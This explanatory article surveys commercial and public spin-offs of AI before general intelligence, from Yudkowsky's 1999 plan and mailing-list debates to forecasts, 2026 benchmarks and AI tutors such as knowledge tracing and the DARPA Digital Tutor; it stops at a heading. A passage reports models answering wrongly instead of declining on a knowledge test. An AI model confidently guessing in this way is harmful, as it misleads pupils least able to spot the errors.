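# Commercial and public benefits of AI before general intelligence: tutoring, data mining and the question of timing

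## What is a spin-off of near-human AI?

Near-human artificial intelligence (AI) matches people at many mental tasks but not all of them. General AI would match people at essentially all of them. A spin-off is a product or service that comes out of work towards general AI before that work is finished. Spin-offs can earn money and do good because many useful tasks don't require general AI. A program can teach fractions without knowing contract law, or find fraud in bank records without being able to hold a conversation. Timing mattered to the people who argued about spin-offs around the year 2000 because some of them expected AI to overtake human beings within a decade or so. A product might then be useful too briefly to be worth building.

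### Degrees of ability

In the head office of a small manufacturer, a near-human system might draft the letters, check the accounts and write most of the software, but still be no use in a supplier dispute shaped by ten years of favours and grudges. General AI, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can, could handle the dispute too.

Some writers measure AI by jobs instead of tasks. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* follows a survey by Müller and Bostrom, who asked AI researchers about machines that could do most jobs as well as an ordinary worker. This is a lower standard, since the machines wouldn't have to do every job or match experts. According to a summary of *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for human-level systems, "AI+" for systems above that level and "AI++" for systems far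 above it. Near-human AI is below all three levels.

A singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which change may be too fast to plan for. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create such an intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. An example of such an intelligence would be a machine that designs better computers than any engineer can, using designs that no engineer can follow.

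One proposed route uses a seed AI, a system that is at first less able than a person but is designed to rewrite itself into something far more able. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) based its strategy on this idea. One stage was a self-optimizing compiler. A compiler is a program that turns code written by people into instructions for a machine, and one that could improve its own code would run faster and could use the time saved to look for further improvements. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough, because he expected such a program to become a very efficient version of the same design, whereas a seed AI would have to invent new designs.

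Recursive self-improvement is the process a seed AI would go through, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. Simple arithmetic shows why people disagree so widely about its pace. Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which never exceeds 24 months, however many redesigns follow. If every redesign instead takes twelve months, only two are finished in that time.

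The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for runaway self-improvement, as Yudkowsky recounts on his website. In the plan, Yudkowsky expected something close to it. He argued that an AI near human level could redesign itself to run more efficiently, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and pass through the human range quickly, because there is no reason for the process to level off where evolution happened to leave people. This argument relies on reasoning about a feedback loop, without measurements or an estimate of how much each redesign would shorten the next.

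The figure matters for spin-offs because it helps determine the length of the useful period, the time between the first valuable near-human AI and a singularity. That period might last only months if acceleration is steep, or generations if there is none.

Most of today's candidates for near-human AI are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can then converse, write and code, usually after further training. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. If a shopkeeper wants to know why profits fell in March, an agent can open the accounts, write a short program to compare the months, run it, fix any errors and report the answer.

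### The early uses in *The Plan to Singularity*

Yudkowsky wrote the plan in 1999 and 2000. He thought building a seed AI was too large a task for any one team, so he wanted spin-offs based on simpler AI to grow into a whole industry that would provide money and programmers for the work.

The simpler AI would consist of a common core and a set of modules, each for one field. A module would represent the objects in its field, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent a design that meets the goal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, cash-flow analysis, a programmer would write only the part that concerned cash flow, and the core would supply prediction, planning and optimization. If the core had already learned to look for anomalies in another field, it would look for them in cash flow too after a little experience. A language module added later could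 let a manager ask the system questions in ordinary sentences.

For the first releases he expected three uses: rapid prototyping, exploratory programming and knowledge mining. Knowledge mining is close to what most people now call data mining, searching large collections of records for patterns that predict or explain something. With more work and more computing power he foresaw programs that would

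- translate between data formats and between communication protocols,
- learn a user's frequent actions and adapt the interface to them,
- move code from one operating system or programming language to another, and
- spot bugs.

He also said someone might write modules for chess, inventory restocking and stock prices, though he expected the main market to be help for programmers.

None of this software existed. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the first version was only an idea, and the best precedent he could cite was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and circuit design. He estimated that the system would take two to three years to do anything impressive, another year to reach a release fit for business, and four years in all to gain many users. With 2010 as the target date for a singularity, that left about six years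 in which the software could be useful.

Yudkowsky's plan also included AI tutors, which are software that chooses work for a learner and responds to the learner's answers. He listed "Teacher AIs" among the side-effect applications he wanted to speed up, so by 2000 the idea was circulating among people planning for a singularity. It is unclear whether anyone in those circles had proposed it earlier, but they did not originate it. Fortune (2023) traces computer tutoring to the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote some of the first educational software, and Education Week (2007) reports that the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon and the US Department of Education had funded research on intelligent tutoring systems since the 1970s.

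Yudkowsky soon added a notice that much of the plan had become obsolete since July 2000, when the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit it had called for, was founded. He had come to think that a small private team might build a seed AI with far fewer resources, so there might be no need to start an AI industry. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he hoped. The early uses therefore lost their place in the plan because his strategy changed, not because anyone had tried them and failed.

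### What could be sold in six months?

In January 2002 a poster who signed as Reason raised the matter on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. Reason had found very little written about what lies between the first tools and a working, if crude, general intelligence. Those tools included Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had proposed in the plan, and Cyc, Lenat's later project, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *AI Reboots* reports that Cyc has 1.37 million assertions and can reason well enough to distinguish roughly 30 meanings of the word "in". Reason noted that an investor in a software company expects revenue within six months, and asked what an AI company could sell by then and what the improved version would be a year in.

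In *Re: rambling question on AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that six months would yield "a toy program that is totally off the development path to general AI". He argued that a crude general intelligence is itself a halfway stage, at which the modules exchange information but the system as a whole does nothing interesting, so there is nothing to sell. Anyone who wants a product sooner, he reasoned, has to build something less than general. That takes different work, done in a different way, and only part of it will be useful later.

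In *RE: rambling question on AI*, Reason (2002) was not persuaded. Five developers with four months and a quarter of a million dollars could produce software that sold for half a million, Reason wrote, though it would usually be a compromise version, with the full one a few years behind. Reason asked why AI should be different. Yudkowsky answered that if building AI were no harder in kind than ordinary programming, the singularity would already have happened, probably in the early 1990s. Reason then argued that if the space programme could produce non-stick frying pans, AI development could surely produce something.

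The non-stick frying pan is a bad example of a spin-off because it would have existed without the space programme. Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, discovered the non-stick material PTFE in 1938, twenty years before the United States founded NASA, and the French company Tefal was selling coated pans by 1956. One test of any claimed spin-off is whether the product would have appeared at about the same time without the larger project.

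Reason's general point holds despite the bad example, and Yudkowsky largely granted it. He wrote that plenty could come out of real AI development, some of it comparatively quickly, but not quickly by the standards of an average programming project. They still disagreed about speed and about whether building a saleable system required a detour from the main research. The history of OpenAI, founded in December 2015 to build general AI, gives some support to each side. It offered its first commercial product in June 2020, four and a half years later, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about speed. But the product gave access to a language model from OpenAI's main line of research, which is evidence against the idea that a saleable product had to come from outside that research.

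### Components, by-products and substitutes

The two correspondents were often talking about different things under one name, and the differences affect what a spin-off costs.

A component is a part of the unfinished system that is useful on its own. Reason suggested licensing one to other AI companies. Flare would have been such a component, and Yudkowsky agreed that his institute could have developed it commercially. The main project needs the component anyway, so the extra cost is packaging, selling and supporting it.

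A by-product comes out of the main work without diverting effort from it. Reason's list included consultants trained on the project, a book on AI development and a newsletter. A laboratory that trains a language model as a step towards general AI, and then sells access to it, also has a by-product, because it would have trained the model anyway. Yudkowsky's criterion was that new programmers can take over a genuine spin-off while the core team continues its work.

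A substitute is a simpler product that a team builds instead of the system it set out to build. The six-month toy is one example. Another is an arithmetic drill program with a fixed list of questions, if the company that made it meant to build general AI and needed something to sell. Yudkowsky would not have called this a spin-off and feared it as a distraction, but a child who learns long division from the program benefits just as much whether or not it counts as one.

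Whether a product is a spin-off or a substitute greatly affects how much benefit it must produce to be worth making. Suppose a project with a budget of $10 million can turn one of its parts into a product for another $500,000. That spin-off is worth making if its revenue or public benefit exceeds $500,000. A substitute that costs $3 million is worth making only if its benefits exceed the full $3 million and also make up for any delay to the main work.

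### Revenue, public benefit and the size of a gain

How much money a spin-off makes is separate from how much good it does. Suppose a family would pay up to $30 a month for an AI tutor and the price is $10. The company gets $10 of revenue, and the family gets $20 of consumer surplus, which is what a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If a charity gives the same tutor away, revenue falls to zero and the surplus rises to $30. A trading firm, by contrast, may earn a great deal from a program that predicts share prices a second before its rivals do, but most of that profit comes from the rivals' losses. Yudkowsky thought it might be better for AI tutors to be free or very cheap, but also that private companies with marketing budgets might spread them faster.

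Even consumer surplus can mislead as a measure of learning, because parents may gladly pay for software that teaches nothing. Comparing pupils who use a tutor with pupils who do not is also not enough. Fortune's article states that students who used Suppes's software had better test results than those who did not, but keen pupils, or pupils with attentive parents, may be the ones who take up such a program, and they would have done better anyway. A randomized trial addresses this by assigning the tutor to pupils by chance. With enough pupils, the two groups start out alike on average in keenness, family income and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tutor.

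Researchers usually report that difference as an effect size in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the treated group's average score minus the untreated group's, divided by the SD. If the SD on a test is 100 points and tutored pupils score 25 points higher on average than untutored pupils, the effect size is 0.25 SD.

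If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile of untreated pupils to about the 60th. A gain of 0.1 SD would move the same pupil to the 54th percentile, and one of 0.5 SD to the 69th. The same gain passes fewer pupils away from the middle, where there are fewer to pass, so 0.25 SD lifts a pupil at the 10th percentile only to about the 15th.

Effect sizes from different trials are not always comparable. A 25-point gain counts as 0.5 SD in a class of similar pupils with an SD of 50 points, but as a smaller effect in a class with more varied scores, even though the pupils gained the same number of points. Tests written to match the software's own exercises also tend to give larger effects than general examinations.

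The number of pupils matters too. In a trial with 100 pupils in each group, a measured gain of 0.25 SD has a margin of error of about ±0.28 SD, so the tutor may have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the margin falls to about ±0.09 SD. Trials that assign whole classes or schools at random need even more pupils, because children who share a teacher tend to get similar results.

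## Which abilities come before general intelligence?

AI tends to become useful early at tasks where there are many digital examples to learn from, answers are easy to check, an occasional mistake does little harm, and a person is available to correct it. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how soon AI will be useful at it. AI has advanced faster at research mathematics, which very few people can do, than at folding laundry.

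### Four features of an early task

Current systems learn from examples. A language model can learn programming from an enormous quantity of existing code, but there is no comparable record of what a good head teacher does in a year, because most of that work happens in corridors and meetings.

If a computer can check the answers, developers can also have a model attempt a problem a thousand times and train it on the attempts that passed. Mathematics suits this method because software can verify the answers, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *AI in math*. This can be true even of unsolved problems. Burnham (2026), in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes a test of 68 such problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, because a proof that passes the check is correct.

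How much error a job can tolerate matters more as the job gets longer. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. If a bank's software wrongly flags a purchase, the customer has to answer a text message, but a wrong dose on a hospital ward can kill a patient.

A model's mistakes matter less when a person checks its work, provided that the person can recognise them and that checking takes less time than doing the work. A programmer who reads a model's code before using it may catch a serious bug and lose only five minutes.

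The table scores five tasks from 0 (poor) to 3 (good) on each feature. The scores are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Digital examples | Cheap checking | Tolerance of error | Person to correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Fraud detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Arithmetic tutoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Nursing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Running a school | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

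Programming loses a point because some bugs reach users. Banks hold millions of payment records, but they may learn of a missed fraud only when a customer complains. Software can mark an answer to 7 × 8 instantly, but it takes a later test to find out whether an explanation worked, and a teacher with thirty pupils can't read every exchange. Nurses have colleagues nearby, but much of their work isn't recorded digitally. The results of running a school take years to appear, and by then it is hard to tell which decision caused them.

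A change of a point or two could reorder the top three, but nursing and running a school would need many more points to match them. The totals don't show when each ability will arrive, because they leave out how difficult the task is for a machine. For example, tutoring software appeared decades before software that writes useful programs, because an early tutor could run on fixed rules and a stock of arithmetic problems.

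A single job also contains very different tasks. Drafting a nurse's shift notes would score far higher than turning a patient in bed, and drawing up a school timetable would score far higher than dealing with a failing teacher. AI can therefore do part of a job long before it can do all of it.

In office work, the order may matter less than the table suggests. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Ability rose steadily across the full range of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The sample contained only text tasks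 that a language model could attempt, so the study doesn't show how far AI lags behind in physical work.

### Corwin's three classes of work

In a December 2004 essay, the AI developer Justin Corwin described how AI might take on more work. Yudkowsky quoted it at length in a reply on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. Corwin expected people to keep the tasks that need human decisions and ordinary programs to keep those that a fixed procedure can handle. AI would take the tasks in between, which are "too general or too expensive to be solved algorithmically" but not complex enough to need a person. In an accounts office, for example, a program would calculate the payroll, AI would read invoices in forty different layouts, and a manager would decide whether to drop a supplier.

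Corwin thought both borders of the middle class would move outward, the upper one as AI became able to make harder decisions and the lower one when using AI became cheaper than writing a program. Suppose a program that sorts customers' letters costs $5,000 to write, while AI sorts them for 10 cents each. A firm with 1,000 letters would pay $100 for the AI and save $4,900. A firm with a million letters would pay $100,000, so it should write the program.

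Language models have complicated the lower border because they also make ordinary programs cheaper to write. If an agent can write the sorting program for $50, the firm with 1,000 letters should go back to an ordinary program, which would cost 5 cents a letter. Some work may therefore pass from people to AI and then to software that AI has written.

Corwin expected limited spin-offs at first, from systems about as intelligent as a simple animal. The best opportunity for ordinary profit would come later, when the main obstacles were training AIs and transferring what one AI had learned to another. Corwin admitted having no real evidence of how long that period would last, and Yudkowsky objected that recursive self-improvement could eliminate it.

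### Hanson's model of wages and growth

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, presents a growth model that also centers on a moving border between people and machines. Hanson ranks the types of job in an economy by how much more productive people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where people's advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves and computers do more of the jobs.

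Each job in the model makes the others more valuable. Better stock control in a warehouse, for instance, means that its drivers make fewer wasted trips. A computer therefore replaces the person in one job while raising the value of people's work in all the others. If *b* is the share of job types that computers do, Hanson's equations make the wage proportional to

output per person × (1 − *b*).

While computers do few jobs, output per person grows faster than people's share of the jobs shrinks, so wages rise. Later the shrinking share can outweigh the growth, and wages fall.

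In one of Hanson's examples, computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22% a year, and people's advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Output per person would rise to about 2.2 times its starting level, but people's share of job types would fall to a third of what it was. By the formula above, wages would fall by about a quarter.

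Incomes need not fall with wages, because people who own a steady share of the machines would also receive what the machines earn. Wages could even keep rising if customers kept paying for services that only humans can provide. Hanson leaves out new kinds of jobs, which might slow the fall in wages, and mostly assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, which rules out recursive self-improvement.

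In this model, spin-offs come mainly during the rising phase, when AI does a minority of jobs and makes the remaining human work more valuable. Computers become cheap enough to do one job after another, with no single date on which someone invents general AI.

### Drexler's case for general ability as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general ability need not arrive as a single machine resembling a mind. People develop AI systems to provide services, such as translation or engineering design, and AI can automate many of the tasks involved in developing those systems. New services then become quicker to develop, including the service of developing further services. Eventually the collection of services could cover nearly everything people want done, without requiring any single system to be a general AI that rewrites itself.

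If Drexler is right, work towards general AI yields a series of useful products. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a half-built general intelligence would give its developers nothing to sell.

The evidence so far partly supports Drexler. AI now helps to develop AI. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. But many of today's services come from one broad model instead of many specialised ones. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, the same model fills in a tax form, works on a circuit board and develops a game. This doesn't refute Drexler's argument, because his definition concerns what systems do, not how many models they use. It does suggest that many new services may arrive at once, whenever a better model comes out.

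### What the experts expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031, writing a bestseller by 2049 and surgery by 2053. They expected two text tasks to come first and surgery last, roughly as one would expect from the four features.

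A larger survey in October 2023 went wrong in an instructive way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers. For each of 39 tasks, respondents estimated when a leading laboratory would be able to build a suitable system within a year. They expected simple Python programs and a good high-school history essay to be among the earliest. They placed truck driving and wiring a new house much later, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, later still. VentureBeat gives the expected wait for this last task as 27 years, which points to 2050.

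It took less than three. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The survey specified a solution without further human input, and whether this one meets that condition is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

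The researchers had expected physical skill sooner, but it was still a weakness in February 2026, when *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) listed feats of manual dexterity among the things AI struggles to do. The four features help explain the reversal. A computer can check a proof and easily discard a thousand failed attempts, whereas someone has to inspect wiring in a wall, and a faulty attempt can start a fire.

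The 2023 answers were inconsistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, three years before the date given for solving a Millennium Prize problem, which is one of those tasks. Different groups of respondents answered the separate task questions, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Wording also made a large difference. Researchers' answers put machines ahead at every task in 17 years when they were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but implied 34 years when they were asked for the chance by particular years.

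Newer surveys still show wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts answered new questions in April and May 2026. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The institute defined general AI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would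 agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. These answers imply about twenty years of highly capable programming AI before general AI.

The software forecast soon looked slow. The experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. In an earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on the problems from one calendar quarter.

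However, forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI compared a set of forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for a test of fixing bugs in real software was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. On a test of open-ended machine-learning problems, the forecast of 1.1 was almost exactly right. Short-range forecasts on a familiar scale have therefore been more accurate than guesses about which abilities will come decades before others.

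### Uneven ability in late 2026

The technology journalist 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

The same model was less dominant outside mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on the software index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it scored 61 on the firm's broad intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's previous flagship.

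Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI nevertheless said the model probably marks the start of general AI. The company's definition requires a system to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which is a lower standard than doing essentially any mental task.

Leading models differ even more in what they do when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test lets a model decline to answer. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often it answered wrongly instead of declining. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model with the mathematics record. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

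Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of profile "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that no single scale can rank such systems against people. Failure or success at one task doesn't prove that a system will fail or succeed at another, so a school can't assume that a model with a strong record in mathematics will be a reliable tutor.

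Guessing is a particular problem for an AI tutor because the pupil is usually the person least able to notice a wrong answer. Suppose each pupil in a class of thirty asks a tutor ten questions in a week, and the model can correctly answer 95% of them. If it guesses at 59% of the remaining 15, the class gets about nine wrong answers. If it guesses at 4%, the class gets fewer than one. Increasing the share of questions the model can answer also reduces errors. A model that can answer 99% and guesses at 59% of the rest gives about 1.8 wrong answers a week, compared with 2.4 for one that can answer 80% and guesses at 4% of the rest.

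These rates come from a test of factual knowledge and may not carry over to schoolwork. In arithmetic, a tutor can also avoid many errors by having an ordinary program calculate the answer before the pupil sees it. That program can't check an explanation of why a character in a story lied, so a reading tutor depends more on a model that flags its uncertain answers, or on a teacher who reviews them.

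## How does an AI tutor work?

Most AI tutors set a problem, read the learner's answer and update an estimate of what the learner knows. They then offer a hint or choose the next problem, and move to a new skill once the estimate is high enough.

Suppose a pupil works out 52 − 38 and types 26 instead of 14. The pupil has taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column (8 − 2 and 5 − 3) instead of borrowing from the tens. A simple drill program would mark the answer wrong and set another problem. An AI tutor should lower its estimate of the pupil's skill at borrowing, but not at subtracting single digits, and then ask which of the two numbers the pupil is taking away.

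### Checking each step

The Cognitive Tutors, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began developing in the early 1980s, do this without a language model. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) reports that about 150 US schools were using the algebra and geometry versions in 1999–2000. Each tutor contains rules for solving problems in the same ways that learners do. For example, one rule divides both sides of an equation of the form *ax* = *b* by *a*. When a learner types a step, the program compares it with the steps that its rules allow at that point. It accepts a match and rejects anything else, including a correct but unusual method that no rule covers.

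A pupil who is stuck can usually ask for three levels of hint. For 2*x* = 12, the first might be a reminder to get *x* on its own, the second advice to divide both sides by the number in front of *x*, and the third an instruction to divide both sides by 2. A pupil could click through to the third hint every time and copy it, but this usually earns no credit. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page on the method behind these tutors, explains that a request for help usually counts as a wrong answer and that only the first attempt at each item matters.

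### Estimating what the learner knows

The estimate usually comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, developed from earlier work by the psychologist Richard Atkinson. The method treats each skill as something a learner either has or lacks. Nobody can observe this directly, so the program calculates a probability from the learner's answers. It needs four quantities for each skill:

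- the prior, which is the probability that the learner has the skill before the first problem,
- the learning rate, the probability that a learner who lacks the skill picks it up at any one attempt,
- the slip rate, the probability that a learner who has the skill answers wrongly, and
- the guess rate, the probability that a learner who lacks the skill answers correctly.

Take borrowing in subtraction, with a prior of 0.40, a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20. Of 100 pupils who fit this description, 40 can borrow, and 36 of them answer the first problem correctly. The other 60 can't, but 12 of them get it right anyway. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from pupils who have the skill, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75. As a formula, the new estimate is

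prior × (1 − slip) ÷ [prior × (1 − slip) + (1 − prior) × guess].

The program then allows for the chance that the pupil learned from the attempt. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79, which becomes the starting point for the next problem. The table continues the example with two possible second answers.

| Answer | Estimate before | After seeing the answer | After allowing for learning |
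|---|---|---|---|
| First problem correct | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Second problem correct | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Second problem wrong | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Corbett and colleagues set the standard for mastery at 0.95. Learners continue with a set of skills until the estimate for every skill in it reaches that level. In the example, two correct answers are just enough to reach it, whereas one right and one wrong answer leave the estimate almost where it started.

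The number of problems a pupil has to do depends on the four quantities. *pyBKT* (Badrinath, Wang and Pardos, 2021) gives common values for algebra skills: a prior of 0.08, a learning rate of 0.30, a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.15. With these values, a pupil needs three correct answers in a row, which raise the estimate to 0.55, 0.92 and then 0.99.

Developers get these values by fitting the model to earlier learners' answers. Inaccurate values can end practice too soon. If developers set the guess rate in the subtraction example at 0.05 when pupils guess correctly 20% of the time, a single correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.93.

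The standard version also leaves out forgetting, so a pupil who mastered fractions in October still counts as having mastered them in March. Badrinath and colleagues describe later versions that account for forgetting, question difficulty and differences between pupils. They also cite a comparison in which adding forgetting alone made the method about as accurate as a neural network on several datasets. Researchers are still working on how best to estimate the quantities, for example in *StanBKT* (2026).

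### Hints written in advance

Knowledge tracing can indicate that a pupil needs help with borrowing, but someone still has to write the help. In the earliest teaching programs, authors wrote everything in advance as frames. A frame was a screen with a question and a prepared next screen for each expected answer. A lesson of ten questions with four possible answers to each has more than a million routes through it. IDA, a US defence research institute, notes that authors had to prepare for every possible state of the learner, which proved impossible even for second-grade subtraction.

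Well-chosen questions make it easier to identify what a pupil has misunderstood. Eedi, a British mathematics platform, has more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. A pupil who chooses 26 for 52 − 38 can immediately get a hint about borrowing. The hint won't help if the pupil clicked at random or reached 26 in a way the question writer hadn't thought of.

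The computer scientist Alan Kay wanted to find out how good such coaching could become. In *changes in outlook with Sugar* (2009), he proposed building the coaching logic for a single course, perhaps eighth-grade science, by brute force. He expected this to be expensive and hoped that AI researchers would later replace the hand-built logic with something more general, since the cost of such systems would otherwise be "astronomical". A project for the US Navy was already trying something similar.

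### The DARPA Digital Tutor

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, wanted to turn new recruits into expert computer technicians in 16 weeks. The Navy sent about 2,000 sailors a year through its basic course for technicians, but crews still referred about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore.

*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the developers began by auditioning computing experts in half-hour tutoring sessions. They chose 24, each for a particular part of the subject. These tutors then taught a 16-week course, mostly one to one, while the developers recorded every session. Finding the tutors and running the course took about half the budget. For each topic, a content author, usually one of the tutors, worked with an engineer to turn the recordings into software,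 and a course architect directed the work.

The software had four main parts:

- The Inference Engine worked out from a sailor's actions how the sailor was trying to solve a problem and what he or she had misunderstood.
- The Instruction Engine chose the next problem and the way to teach it.
- The Conversation Module asked questions and interpreted typed answers, from single words to short paragraphs.
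- The Recommender called a human instructor when the software could not handle the conversation.

Sailors typically spent six hours a day with the tutor, then two hours in a study hall where a Navy instructor taught about five of them. The tutor tracked what they did as they repaired real systems of the kind used at sea. It rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint, and it questioned right answers as well as wrong ones. Everyone spent about a week on each topic, and sailors who finished early got harder problems, whereas a Cognitive Tutor lets learners take as long as they need to reach a fixed standard.

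In March and April 2012, Fletcher and Morrison's institute tested 12 of the tutor's graduates against 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience and 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course. Teams of three spent two and a half days working on faults, taken from Navy records, that crews had failed to solve.

| Group | Problems attempted | Problems solved | Harmful changes left behind, per problem |
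|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | 140 | 104 (74%) | 0.30 |
| Experienced technicians | 100 | 52 (52%) | 0.98 |
| Classroom course, 35 weeks | 87 | 33 (38%) | 1.01 |

The Digital Tutor teams beat the experienced technicians by 4.19 SD on the total troubleshooting score. This figure is hard to compare with results from schools because each group had only four teams, and average ability varies less between teams than between individuals. On an individual written test, the Digital Tutor sailors still led by 3.11 SD, although Fletcher and Morrison think the experienced technicians were probably at a disadvantage because their duties at sea had been narrow.

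Training was not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The classroom graduates were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, and commanders had picked the experienced technicians as especially capable. Both choices should have put the Digital Tutor's sailors at a disadvantage. Those sailors also scored slightly lower on a test of general ability.

Security was the exception, with the Digital Tutor teams earning 44% of the points in the exercise and the experienced technicians 69%, though with so few teams the gap could be due to chance. The expert who was to teach security had been recalled to other duties, and much of that part of the course became lectures. If the Digital Tutor sailors had simply been more able, they should have done well in security too, so the result suggests that the teaching mattered.

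The software may not have been the important part of the teaching. Human tutors had taught an earlier group of 12 sailors for 15 of the 16 weeks. On two parts of the same written test, that group averaged 144 points and the Digital Tutor graduates averaged 158, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from features that both courses shared, such as individual attention and a curriculum built around demanding problems. The software delivered these without a tutor for every sailor.

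A later version trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed, for civilian computing jobs. Six months after the course, all but one of those who had looked for such work had found it, at a median salary of $73,000. There was no comparison group.

The Navy put the tutor into use. Navy News Service reported that 18 technicians had graduated from the first Digital Tutor course at the Navy's school in Pensacola. According to Fletcher, participants at an October 2017 workshop agreed that digital tutors were ready for wider and more routine use, but few similar systems followed.

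Money was one obstacle. Fletcher and Morrison cite an estimate that the classroom route cost about 62% more per learner, but only after counting the years of on-the-job training its graduates would need to catch up. The buyer of a tutor pays at the start, while the savings arrive gradually and often go to a different organisation. Building a tutor also takes expert programmers, because the simpler tools that let teachers write their own lessons can't produce one.

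Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, found the published design details "too scant to build on". Acuitus, a California company that was apparently the contractor, had received more than $50 million from US government agencies, though some of that money may have been for other work. Two start-ups with claimed links to the original team have since turned to mathematics for children. Better documentation would have made a second tutor cheaper, but a new subject would still have needed its own experts, recordings and engineers.

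### What a language model adds

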